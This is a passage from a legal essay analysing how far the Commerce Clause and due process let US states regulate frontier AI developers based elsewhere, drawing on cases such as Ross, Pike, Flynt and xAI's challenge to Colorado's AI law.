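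The Eighth Circuit also compared Minnesota's law to the takeover law in *Edgar*, but this reasoning is weaker. The Supreme Court had described the *Edgar* law as directly regulating transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. The Eighth Circuit relied on the first part of that description and did not discuss the lack of connection. The drug makers held Minnesota licences, and the law applied only if their drugs reached Minnesota. If other courts follow the Eighth Circuit, a company that does business in a state could still object when the state regulates one of its sales elsewhere.

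The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls this one of the first major appellate rulings on extraterritoriality since *Ross*. The ruling's main holding is about prices, which no frontier AI law regulates. But AI companies also sell through intermediaries. A developer in California may sell a software firm in Ohio access to its model, and the firm's product may then reach users in Minnesota. A Minnesota rule on the terms of the developer's sale to the Ohio firm would closely resemble the rule that failed.

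### Injuries from conduct elsewhere

A state can also influence distant companies by making them pay for harm after it happens. Local governments in Boulder, Colorado, sued fossil fuel companies under state law for damage from climate change. Most of the emissions took place outside Colorado, but the governments say the injuries are local.

The Colorado Supreme Court let the claims proceed without deciding whether they would succeed. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the two dissenting justices thought that the Clean Air Act did not authorize the part of the claims about emissions in other states, and that the federal government's primacy in foreign affairs ruled out the part about emissions abroad.

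In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026). The main question is whether federal law precludes state-law claims over injuries from interstate and international greenhouse-gas emissions. The Court also told the parties to argue whether it has jurisdiction to hear the case at this stage, so it could end the appeal without answering the main question. The database lists the argument for October 5, 2026, and records that Justice Samuel Alito would not take part. A tie among the remaining eight justices would leave the Colorado decision in place.

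For AI, the reasoning in *Suncor* will matter more than which side wins. A ruling that the Clean Air Act displaces these claims would have little effect on AI, because Congress has passed no comparable AI statute, but a ruling that harm crossing state lines is inherently a federal matter could seriously hinder Texas in seeking damages from the California developer in the water-treatment example. If Boulder's claims survive, Texas will have a useful precedent for recovering damages after an attack, though it would still need separate authority to set rules for the developer beforehand.

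### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law

In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made the extraterritoriality argument against a state AI law, Colorado's SB24-205. The law, which concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and to disclose the risks. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty.

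xAI made two commerce claims in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The first was that the law's burdens on interstate trade far outweighed its local benefits. The second was that Colorado was regulating conduct wholly outside the state, contrary to the Commerce Clause and the horizontal separation of powers. xAI relied heavily on the footnote in *Ross* for the second claim, and also cited due process and the equality of the states.

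The complaint focused on the law's definition of a consumer as any Colorado resident. The law did not require the resident to be in Colorado when the AI system affected them. xAI described a health-care company with no Colorado offices that uses xAI's model, Grok. If the company used Grok in a medical decision about a Colorado resident at a clinic in another state, the Colorado law could apply to xAI. xAI cited a 2022 Eighth Circuit decision against a Minnesota bullion-trading law that covered trades with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world.

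The clinic example is a good argument against applying the law to that visit but a weaker one against the whole law. xAI is headquartered in California and has no offices in Colorado, but the complaint acknowledges that Grok has many registered users there and that Colorado businesses are among its customers. xAI therefore has an obvious connection with the state. A judge could block the law for decisions made outside Colorado and still let the state enforce it for Coloradans who use Grok there.

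xAI also pointed out that neither it nor Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has its headquarters in Colorado. This does not prove discrimination. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations in Maryland, although Maryland had no oil producers and the ban fell entirely on companies from elsewhere. New York and Illinois could give the same answer if developers complain that their laws mostly affect Californian companies.

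The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department argued under the Equal Protection Clause that Colorado's law would make developers discriminate by race, sex and religion. If that objection is correct, it applies regardless of which state a developer is in, so California could not impose the same rule on xAI either.

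xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge then protected developers from penalties for violations up to 14 days after any decision on a preliminary injunction. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the replacement bill that reached Governor Jared Polis as narrower and more focused on disclosure. The pause left the commerce claims without a ruling, and xAI's complaint has no weight as precedent.

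### A rule to publish a safety plan

If a state required every company that sells access to a frontier model there to publish a safety plan, the rule should survive an extraterritoriality challenge. Like Proposition 12, it would apply to companies that choose to enter the state's market, but it would burden them less because a company could use the same plan in every state.

Older cases on product labels also help the state. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to a Vermont law that required labels on products containing mercury. The Sixth Circuit rejected a similar challenge to Ohio's rules on milk labels in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Boggs* (2010). A developer could still object that a state was compelling it to speak, as xAI did in Colorado, but that First Amendment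 objection would also apply to a law in the developer's home state.

The three frontier laws require a large developer to follow its plan as well as publish it. If a company in Washington state promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, New York could seek a penalty for conduct that took place in Washington. New York would have a good argument for the penalty if the company sold the model to New Yorkers, because the company wrote the promise itself and the state has an ordinary interest in whether sellers tell its residents the truth.

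That answer is much weaker for a model the company keeps inside its Washington offices. New York's territorial clause avoids most of the difficulty, but California's SB 53 has no such clause. If California tried to enforce SB 53 against a Texas developer that had never trained, sold or run a model in California, the developer could invoke both parts of the *Ross* footnote. Even a court that did not read SB 53 narrowly could refuse to enforce it against that developer and leave the law intact for everyone else.

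The Illinois audit requirement is more open to challenge. If a developer is in California, much of the auditor's work will happen there, and a challenger would compare the Illinois rules on auditors' pay and financial interests to Indiana's rules on security contracts. Illinois could reply that auditors check statements made to the public, as they do for companies that sell securities, and that the state lets developers choose their own safety methods. This reply seems stronger the more Illinois limits the requirement to developers that offer models in the state.

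### A rule to test before offering the model

A state could go further and forbid companies from offering a frontier model until they have tested it for specified dangers. None of the three frontier laws requires such a test. The rule would probably be valid if the state limited it to models offered within its borders. It would be easier to defend than Proposition 12 in one respect, because a test for dangerous capabilities measures the product that residents will use, whereas California was concerned with how farmers treated animals in other states.

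The wording would matter. A law could bar anyone from offering a model in Texas unless tests show that it refuses to help make nerve agents. The developer could run the tests wherever and however it liked, provided the results were sound. If Texas also specified the security firm at the developer's laboratory, the qualifications of its engineers and the equipment they must use, the law would start to resemble Indiana's.

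Sales through intermediaries cause a different problem. Texas might apply its testing rule to any developer whose model reaches a Texan inside another company's product, even if the developer sold access only to a firm in Ohio. The developer could then raise the objection that succeeded against Minnesota. Texas could reduce this legal risk by placing the testing duty on whoever offers the finished product in Texas. The Ohio firm would then have to obtain test results from the developer or stay out of the Texas market.

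A developer can also avoid the rule by withdrawing from the state. Four justices in *Ross* mentioned withdrawal as one of the pork producers' choices, along with complying and keeping the pork for California separate. The balancing of burdens depends partly on whether a developer can separate its customers in this way and how much that would cost. Withdrawal limits the protection Texas gets. If the California developer stopped serving Texans, the man in Ohio could still open an account and use the untested model to plan an attack on Texas water plants.

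### A rule against training the model anywhere

A state might respond to that gap by prohibiting the dangerous activity itself. Suppose Texas made it illegal for anyone, anywhere, to train a frontier model above a certain size. Texas could enforce the ban against training in Texas, but the ban would almost certainly fail against a company that trains in Oregon and has no business in Texas. It would directly regulate conduct in another state by people with no connection to Texas and override Oregon's decision to allow the work.

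Texas's best reply would be that a catastrophe would spread beyond Oregon. The Supreme Court held in *Strassheim v. Daily* that a state may punish some conduct elsewhere that causes harm at home. But the defendant in that case had helped defraud the state of Michigan, while the Oregon company has not harmed anyone and may never do so. If a risk of future harm were enough, any state could claim power over every large training run in the country, along with most pathogen research and nuclear power plants, and could forbid them even if every other state allowed them.

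The answer is less certain if the Oregon company also sells an older, smaller model in Texas. The company then has a connection with the state, so the wording of the *Ross* footnote no longer covers it. Texas would still be regulating a training run in Oregon that is unrelated to the company's Texas sales. The Eighth Circuit's approach would favour the company, as would the due process cases, which require a connection with the specific events a state wants to regulate. Texas could try to reach the same result by barring any company that trains a prohibited model elsewhere from selling AI products in the state. Formally, that would be a condition on local sales, which *Ross* generally allows, but it would be unrelated to how the company made the product it sells there. *Ross* does not settle whether a state may impose such a condition.

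## Whether one national model makes state rules too burdensome

A state rule that covers only AI models sold within the state can still face the objection that it burdens the rest of the country too much. This objection also comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, but it concerns the size of the burden rather than where the regulated conduct happens. It is particularly strong for AI because a developer usually trains one frontier model and sells it everywhere, so a change that satisfies one state may reach users in all of them.

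### The balancing test

Courts weigh such burdens under a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Bruce Church, a farming company, grew unusually good cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and took them 31 miles to its packing sheds in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack the melons before they left the state, so that buyers would know they came from Arizona. To obey, the company would have had to spend about $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need.

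The Court struck down the order. Under its test, a state law that treats local and outside businesses evenly and serves a legitimate local interest is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "clearly" favours the state, because a law whose burden only slightly exceeds its benefits will survive. Judges also consider whether the state could achieve its aim just as well with less effect on interstate trade.

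Arizona's interest in labelling melons was slight, and its order forced work to move into the state, a kind of requirement the Court views with particular suspicion. The Court contrasted the order with local safety laws, which it has long accepted. The three frontier AI laws are easier to defend because they concern safety and do not require developers to move any work.

But a state cannot win just by citing safety. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina says judges look for red flags. His example is an Iowa law that banned 65-foot trucks, which were standard in nearby states. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads into smaller vehicles. The Supreme Court did not believe the longer trucks were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed, and struck the law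 down.

### How the pork case affects the test

The farm groups that challenged California's Proposition 12 also made a *Pike* claim. They lost it five to four, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why.

Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no neutral way to compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objection to cruel farming. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought the farm groups had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, because farmers could adapt or leave the California market, and other producers might take their place. The four dissenters rejected both arguments and would have sent the case back to the lower court.

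| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the farm groups allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Barrett, Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can judges generally weigh economic costs against benefits of a different kind? | Sotomayor, Kagan, Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |

So the farm groups had a majority on each question and still lost. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did.

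It is unclear which reasoning lower courts must follow. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the four-vote opinion on substantial burden controls. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023) doubts this. Five justices rejected that opinion, but Mezzina thinks there is an argument that it still controls under the Supreme Court's rule for finding the binding rationale in a divided decision. Gorsuch himself wrote that the result depended equally on both lines of reasoning.

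If the four-vote opinion controls, an AI developer would have to show harm to the interstate market, not just to its own preferred way of doing business. Chief Justice Roberts drew a similar line in his dissent, according to Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023). He disagreed with the four justices about which kind of harm the pork industry had suffered.

Barrett's position could matter more for AI than it did for pork. She thought the farm groups had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and she would have let the case continue if a court could have compared that burden with the law's benefits. The benefits of a frontier AI law are deaths and property damage avoided, and government agencies often put a money value on both. A judge who shares Barrett's view might be willing to weigh an AI law's burdens against its benefits. That would help a developer get its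 case heard, but it would also let the state argue for the law's benefits. Gorsuch's opinion, which Barrett joined on this point, treated health benefits as hard to weigh too, so she might see an AI law's benefits the same way.

### The argument from a single model

The fullest argument that state AI rules burden the whole country comes from Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. It has three steps:

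1. Training a frontier model takes months and costs too much for a developer to train a separate one for each state.
2. A state rule that changes how a developer trains its model therefore changes the model that people in every other state receive.
3. People in those states then live with the choices of legislators they did not elect.

Frazier concludes that only the federal government should regulate the development of frontier models, while states should regulate how people use them locally. He argues that *Ross* is different because farmers can build new pens for California's pigs, whereas training one model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else is "a billion dollar undertaking".

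The pork industry made much the same argument against California's Proposition 12. Californians eat 13% of the country's pork, and farm groups told the Supreme Court that processors cut up a single pig and sell the parts nationwide. The Court ruled for California despite this argument. Hord (2025), testifying to Congress for the industry, made the related complaint that farmers must raise the entire hog in compliance even though Proposition 12 covers only some pork products.

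AI developers have a stronger argument than pork producers that state rules are too burdensome. A farmer can house some sows in larger pens and the rest in smaller ones, and a processor can track which meat came from which, but a developer with one training run can't divide it in a comparable way.

But the billion-dollar figure is a poor measure of the legal burden. Frazier gives no breakdown, and the figure is for a second training run, which a developer would need only if two states' rules contradicted each other. Suppose New York required developers to remove certain papers on pathogens from their training data, and no other state required them to keep those papers. A developer could remove them once and train one model for the whole country. The burden would be the cost of removing the papers, plus any loss to biologists elsewhere who wanted a model trained on them. That loss might be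 serious, but its size has no obvious connection to the price of a training run.

A developer can also fine-tune a finished model for one state. This costs far less than training a new model, but the developer would then have two versions to test and maintain. Fine-tuning would not satisfy a rule about the original training data.

For comparison, Perault and Ramaswamy report that the industry costs at issue in *Ross* were between $290 million and $348 million. Five justices thought the farm groups had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and four did not, so even a cost of that size does not guarantee that a challenge will succeed.

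Frazier's argument about unelected legislators relies on the equality of the states, and holds that California's huge economy should give it no more authority over other Americans than a small state has. But Gorsuch used the same principle to defend Proposition 12. He reasoned that if courts struck down California's rules because companies could not afford to leave its market, small states would have more power over sales within their borders than large ones. Frazier could avoid this problem by arguing that no state, whatever its size, may regulate how developers train models. But a court could then strike down a training rule without measuring its burden, which would look much like the automatic rule against effects in other states that the Court rejected in *Ross*.

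### Services that vary by location

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives the opposing view. It starts with *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, in which a federal district court struck down a New York law on adult material online. The court assumed that website operators could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else. On that assumption, an operator could obey New York's law only by changing its site for the entire country, just as Frazier's developer would have to change its model.

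The essay argues that it is out of date to assume online companies cannot adapt their products to each state's rules. Companies can now locate users, verify their identities and switch features on or off by state, and AI companies already adapt their products to privacy and consumer laws in different places. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires some pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and it acknowledged how much the internet had changed since the Court's early internet cases. The essay concludes that a developer who challenges a state law should have to produce concrete evidence that complying is infeasible or far too costly.

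The factual point is persuasive. Utah's 2024 social media law, for example, required companies to identify which Utah account holders were minors with at least 95% accuracy (*Zoulek v. Hass*, D. Utah 2024), so Utah's legislators evidently expected companies to be able to treat Utahns differently. The legal point is less secure, because *Paxton* was a First Amendment case and did not apply *Pike*. The essay's claim that existing state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state is also too generous to California's SB 53, which has no territorial limit in its text.

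Frazier writes mostly about training, while the Harvard essay is mostly about the service a company provides once its model is trained. A developer can require identification from Texans but not Ohioans while running the same model for both. But knowing where a customer lives does not help the developer obey a rule about the data it has already used to train that model.

Location controls also fail for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the developer of such a model cannot keep it out of New York even if it does not want to operate there. Roberts raised a similar concern in his dissent in *Ross*. The American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat* quotes a phrase about compliance "even by producers who do not wish to sell" in the regulated market, and that description could fit an open-weight developer.

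Perault and Ramaswamy worry most about start-ups, which often have no compliance staff and may offer their products for free, so they can't cover compliance costs by raising prices. But they were writing about an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act. The heaviest duties in all three frontier laws now apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so this concern is much weaker than it was in 2025.

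### Which duties a developer can vary by state

| Duty | Can the developer vary it by state? | Likely burden on people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | No, but one plan can serve every state | Low |
| Report incidents | Partly: the facts are the same, but deadlines and recipients differ | Low |
| Filter a model's answers | Yes for an online service, no for open weights | Low for an online service |
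| Check users' identities | Yes for an online service, no for open weights | Low for an online service |
| Test a model before release | Not the test itself, but an online service can delay release in one state | Low unless the developer changes the model or delays it everywhere |
| Limit how a developer trains | No | Possibly high |

As Perault and Ramaswamy object, a company could not obey New York's law with a safety plan that covered only risks in New York. But that need not make the law burdensome, because a company that has written one national plan can publish the same document for every state that requires one.

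A publication requirement is more burdensome if a state makes it a condition of releasing a model in the rest of the country. On the a16z panel, held before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, William Jay said some of the state laws under discussion would stop a developer from marketing a model anywhere until it had filed its disclosures. He accepted that the paperwork might be light but objected to a company needing one state's permission to sell in the others. Allon Kedem replied that state courts might read such laws as covering only sales or use within the state. Under that reading, a developer that missed a filing in Illinois could still release its model in Ohio.

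A testing requirement is harder to classify because its effect depends largely on what the developer does when a model fails. The developer could withhold the model from the state, add a filter for users there, or retrain it. Only retraining would change the model for everyone. The burden would also grow if many states required different tests for the same danger. Each test might be manageable alone, but together they could delay every release by months. A court hearing a challenge to one state's law would have to decide whether to count the other states' tests against that law.

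Frazier's argument fits limits on training best, and none of the three frontier laws contains one.

### Local benefits from a national rule

The rules that are easiest to confine to one state often protect that state the least. In the water-plant example, Texas could require filters and identity checks for users in Texas without much burden on anyone else. The attacker in Ohio would never encounter them. A limit on training would change the model he uses, but also the model every legitimate user in the country uses. The rules that would best protect Texans against misuse by people in other states are therefore also the most vulnerable under *Pike*.

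The *Pike* test also refers to *local* benefits. Suppose a state has 4% of the country's population, and its rule reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. If the damage would be spread evenly, the rule is worth $100 million a year to the country and $4 million to the state's own residents. If compliance costs developers $10 million a year, the national benefit is ten times the cost, but the cost is two and a half times the local benefit. A court that counted all the costs and only the local benefits would undervalue almost any state rule against a danger that crosses borders. The Supreme Court has never attached a number to "clearly excessive," so it is unclear whether a cost of two and a half times the local benefit would qualify.

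A state could correctly reply that its residents' safety is a local benefit no matter how many other people share it, but that argument would let it count only the $4 million. To count the rest, the state would need a court to accept lives saved in Ohio as a reason to uphold an Illinois law. The Court did not have to decide this in *Ross*. The farm groups in that case conceded that states may act on even "imperfectly understood" health risks from goods sold within their borders. A similar approach would help a state defend a rule against a danger that no one can estimate well, but it would not settle whose lives a judge should count.

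Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the local benefits are probably small, because a malicious developer could complete all the required paperwork and still offer a dangerous model. This understates the current laws, which let a state penalize a large developer that breaks its own published safety commitments. But the major developers had published safety frameworks before California required them. To the extent that the laws make companies do what they would have done anyway, both the burden and the benefit are small. The state's best counterargument is that a legal duty makes it harder for a company to abandon its safeguards when a competitor gets ahead.

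### What a court would need to know

Users in other states, the people Frazier is most concerned about, may not be able to bring a *Pike* claim. In *Zoulek*, the Utah court dismissed such a claim by social media users because they had not shown an injury to any interstate commerce of their own. One trial court's decision does not bind judges elsewhere, and a business that buys access to a model would have a better case than someone who uses it at home. In the part of his opinion that four justices supported, Gorsuch also doubted that the farm groups could sue on behalf of out-of-state shoppers. A developer would probably have to bring the case itself and show that the harm extended beyond its own profits.

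To show that a state's rule is too burdensome, a developer would need records of what the rule added to its costs, beyond the safety work it already did. It would also have to explain why it could not comply by using a filter, a fine-tuned version or a delayed release in that state. Evidence that people elsewhere received a worse model, paid more or waited longer because of the rule would help most. To defend the rule, the state would want examples of dangers that the required tests or audits found and the developer then fixed, and some reason to think a narrower rule would have missed them.

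No court examined such evidence in *Ross*, because the farm groups lost on the wording of their complaint. No court examined it for xAI's *Pike* claim against Colorado either.

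## Whether a developer's home state can govern use elsewhere

Most large frontier developers are based in California, so the state can regulate them within its own borders. But most of their customers live elsewhere, so a California rule about how a developer treats its customers will mostly affect people who cannot vote in California.

Whether a developer's home state can govern use elsewhere depends on whose conduct it regulates and where that conduct takes place. California could regulate what a developer does at its San Francisco office, such as screening requests for signs of a planned attack, or what the same company does at a data centre in Oregon. It could also try to regulate the customers, including a man in Ohio who plans to attack water-treatment plants in Texas.

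### Wrongdoing inside the state

The best authority for home-state regulation is a shareholder suit against Diamond Multimedia, a San Jose company that made computer graphics hardware. Its shares rose above $40 in December 1995 and fell as low as about $9 after the company revealed in June 1996 that it would make a loss. Joanne Pass sued on behalf of buyers across the country, alleging that executives had inflated the price with false statements while selling their own shares.

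California law made it unlawful to manipulate share prices "in this state". In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999), Diamond Multimedia argued that only people who had traded in California could sue. Five of the California Supreme Court's seven justices disagreed. They read "in this state" as describing where the manipulation happened, so a buyer in New York could recover damages for false statements that executives had made in San Jose.

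Securities firms objected that this reading would violate the Commerce Clause. The California Supreme Court answered that the law regulated only manipulation in California, not share sales in other states. It compared the case to a product liability suit, in which a person injured in another state can already sue the California manufacturer of a defective product. Texans hurt in the water-plant attack could use the same reasoning against the California developer if they could show that unlawful conduct by the developer in California contributed to their injuries.

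The opinion also bears on how to count a law's local benefits. The justices accepted that a state cannot justify a burden on interstate trade on the ground that it protects people in other states, but they found that California had interests of its own. Fraud in San Jose can hurt Californians as well as New Yorkers, and California companies need investors in other states to trust them. A frontier AI law could rest on similar interests, since a model that escapes its developer's control in San Francisco may well do damage there first.

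Kevin Frazier, who thinks only Congress should regulate how companies develop frontier models, rejects this kind of reasoning. In a recorded conversation, a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, he complains that some sponsors of state bills openly say they are acting for the whole American people. He thinks that admission alone shows they have exceeded their state's authority. He compares letting states regulate AI development to letting California redesign the engine of every American car.

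The point about motive is weak. The justices in *Diamond* decided the case based on where the prohibited conduct took place, and they thought legislators could reasonably want to deter fraud that harmed people across the country. The engine comparison is stronger, because a rule that changes a model changes it for every customer. But it concerns the size of the burden, and a rule on screening or record-keeping might not change the model.

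Justice Janice Rogers Brown, who dissented in *Diamond*, quoted a 1968 letter in which the securities law's main drafter conceded that "California cannot rule the United States". By the time she wrote, a federal statute signed in November 1998 had sent most securities class actions to federal court, although it came too late to affect Pass's lawsuit. A home state can set rules that protect the whole country, but Congress can remove the subject from state control if it dislikes the result.

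### What a resident company does elsewhere

A state also has some power over its own people after they leave. Florida banned gathering sponges in diving suits. In March 1938, Lambiris Skiriotes, a professional diver from Tarpon Springs, used diving equipment about six nautical miles off the Florida coast. He argued that the state's criminal law reached only three nautical miles from shore.

In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Florida citizen's conviction for using diving equipment to collect sponges, without deciding where Florida's waters ended. It held that a state may govern its own citizens on the high seas if it has a legitimate interest and its rule does not conflict with an act of Congress. Federal law set a minimum size for sponges but did not cover diving equipment, so Florida could add its own rule.

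*Skiriotes* allowed Florida to apply its law to a diver at sea, but it does not show that California can regulate a company's conduct in Oregon, because nobody else governed the water where Skiriotes was diving. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *The Hamilton*, an earlier case in which Delaware law applied to a death at sea after two ships owned by Delaware corporations collided. It stressed that those events took place "within no other territorial jurisdiction". Oregon has its own legislature, which may want different rules for data centres.

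*The Hamilton* also complicates the idea of a home state. The Court reasoned that the two shipowners existed only because Delaware law had created them. A developer headquartered in California may be a Delaware corporation, and then both states could claim to be its home state.

The justices described federal power more broadly, saying Congress can regulate Americans even in foreign countries if it does not infringe the rights of other nations or their nationals. The Court had earlier upheld a federal law that required an American living in France to come home and testify.

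California's Resale Royalty Act of 1976 tested whether a state can regulate a sale in another state because the seller is a resident. The act required a 5% payment to the artist on many resales of fine art if "the seller resides in California or the sale takes place in California". Artists and their estates sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay for unpaid royalties. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015), a Ninth Circuit majority struck out the clause about the seller's residence and kept the rest of the act. In *Close v. Sotheby's* (2018), the same court held, on a separate ground, that federal copyright law overrides the royalty for sales since the start of 1978.

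The majority imagined a Californian who keeps a part-time apartment in New York. She buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. California law would require her to pay the artist a royalty, even though the sculpture, the artist and the buyer have never been to California. The majority thought her living in California was too weak a connection to justify regulating that sale.

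Judge Stephen Reinhardt disagreed about Californian sellers. He saw the royalty as a rule about what Californians do with money they have already received, so in his view it did not regulate the New York sale. Judge Marsha Berzon would have left the question open, because no Californian seller was a party to the case. In the three opinions, no judge defended the act's requirement that New York auction houses withhold the money and find the artist.

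How much of the *Sam Francis* ruling survives is uncertain. The majority relied on a broad reading of *Healy*, the beer-price case, and the Supreme Court later rejected that reading in *Ross*, the pork case. The ruling looks more vulnerable on Californian sellers than on the auction houses, because the *Ross* footnote about people "with no connection to the State" does not describe a Californian seller. California has since suggested that *Sam Francis* is no longer good law, but the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the question in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025).

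### A licence with conditions

*Flynt* shows a more promising way for a home state to influence what a company does elsewhere. California licenses cardrooms, where players bet against one another and pay the house a fee, but generally bans casinos outside tribal land. It refuses a cardroom licence to anyone who controls a casino-style business or owns more than 1% of one, even if the business is lawful in Nevada. Three cardroom operators who lived in California sued because they wanted to invest in casinos in other states.

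The Ninth Circuit upheld the restriction. The judges reasoned that California was regulating who could run a cardroom in California and did not forbid people in general to invest in casinos elsewhere. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing in their *Reply Brief* (2025) that the decision had "unleashed a new state power" and let a state split up a national industry.

By the same method, California could license frontier laboratories and refuse a licence to any company that runs an unmonitored frontier model anywhere in the world. *Flynt* would help the state defend such a law. It would also help Texas defend a law that barred a company from the Texas market for training a prohibited model in Oregon. But the Ninth Circuit relied on the states' long-standing authority over gambling and on the small number of cardroom licence holders. An AI developer would answer that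 its business is national and that the condition would affect many millions of users.

### Statutes that do not say where they apply

A home state's law may also cover less conduct than the state has power to regulate. California courts presume that a statute applies only within the state unless its wording, purpose, subject or history indicates otherwise. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the state's highest court applied this presumption and held that California's compensation law did not cover a fisherman's injury in Alaska while he was under contract to a California company. The justices in *Diamond* distinguished that case because the alleged fraud, unlike the fisherman's injury, had taken place in California.

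The same court's fullest modern discussion of the presumption is in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained Oracle's customers, sometimes in California but more often elsewhere. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in California. It refused to apply California's unfair competition law to overtime they worked in other states, even though Oracle had decided mainly in California to classify them as ineligible for overtime pay. The court reasoned that an employer breaks the law by failing to pay overtime that is due, not merely by misclassifying an employee.

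*Diamond* and *Sullivan* both concerned decisions made by managers in California that hurt people elsewhere. The results differ because the statutes prohibited different things. In *Diamond*, the false statements were unlawful as soon as executives made them in San Jose, whereas in *Sullivan*, Oracle's decision became a violation only when a worker in another state went unpaid.

The wording of a duty on AI developers could therefore decide whether it covers users in other states. Suppose a California statute penalized a developer for "permitting an attack" through its model. The developer could argue that the violation happened in Ohio, where the attacker typed his requests, or in Texas, where people were hurt. If the statute instead required the developer to review suspicious accounts within 24 hours, the violation would happen wherever the reviewers and their managers work.

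California's SB 53 already imposes some duties of this kind. When a large developer in San Francisco violates its own published safety framework, it does so largely through choices its staff make there. A court could apply the statute to those choices without giving it any effect outside California, even if all the people at risk live in Texas.

The presumption is only a rule for reading statutes, so legislators can overcome it by stating clearly that a duty covers users everywhere. The constitutional limits on where California may regulate would still apply.

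### An order to monitor every user

Suppose California did state this clearly. It orders every developer with its headquarters in the state to screen all users' requests for planned attacks, wherever the users live, to have people review the suspicious ones, and to close the accounts of those who are planning harm. No current state frontier law requires this. The order has several parts, and California's legal position differs among them:

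| What California requires | Where the conduct takes place | California's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in San Francisco review suspicious accounts | California | Strong |
| Those staff close an Ohio user's account | California, with effects in Ohio | Strong |
| A team in Seattle reviews accounts by California's methods | Washington state | Uncertain |
| An Ohio software firm identifies its own customers to the developer | Ohio | Weak if California orders the firm to do it, stronger if the developer must ask |
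| The Ohio user stops planning attacks | Ohio | Very weak |

Closing the account matters most for preventing an attack. It changes what a person in Ohio can do, but so does any California company's decision to stop serving a customer there. The developer makes that decision in San Francisco and carries it out through systems it controls. In the sculpture sale in *Sam Francis*, by contrast, the seller's home address was the only connection to California.

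California has less power over an answer once the developer has delivered it. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), which the Ninth Circuit discussed in *Flynt*, California had required companies to incinerate medical waste from the state even after they had taken it to a state that allowed a different treatment. The judges held that California could not control the waste once it had left the state. By analogy, California can restrict what a developer sends to Ohio, but it cannot regulate what the recipient does with an answer just because the answer came from San Francisco.

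If California specified the working hours and qualifications of a review team in Seattle, its order would resemble the Indiana rules on out-of-state factories that the Seventh Circuit struck down. California would do better to regulate the developer's managers in San Francisco. It could forbid them to give anyone access to a model without effective screening, and let them decide where the screening happens.

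Many users reach a model through another company's product, and the developer may not know who they are. An Ohio software firm that sells such a product resembles the New York auction houses, so California would struggle to impose duties on it directly. California could instead forbid the developer from selling access to firms that refuse to identify dangerous customers. *Flynt* suggests that a court might treat this as regulation of the California developer, even though the Ohio firm would be under nearly as much pressure as if California regulated it directly.

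California has little basis for punishing the Ohio user himself. *Skiriotes* does not help because he is not a Californian, and *Diamond* does not fit him well because he typed his requests in Ohio. If he had broken into the developer's computers or aimed his attack at Sacramento, California could argue under *Strassheim v. Daily* that he had caused harm inside the state. For an attack on Texas, Texas would have that argument instead. Even if California had a valid charge, it would still have to bring him before a California court.

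### When another government forbids the monitoring

Now suppose Ohio bars AI companies from scanning Ohioans' private conversations without a warrant. Ohio would be regulating a service that people use in Ohio, which *Ross* generally allows. The developer could not serve Ohioans and obey both states.

California's law would not override Ohio's merely because the developer is based in California. The two states are equals, and neither legislature can repeal the other's law. If Ohio allowed scanning with a user's consent, the developer could refuse service to anyone who did not consent. If Ohio banned scanning even with consent, the developer could comply with both laws by no longer serving Ohio, but law-abiding Ohioans would lose the product.

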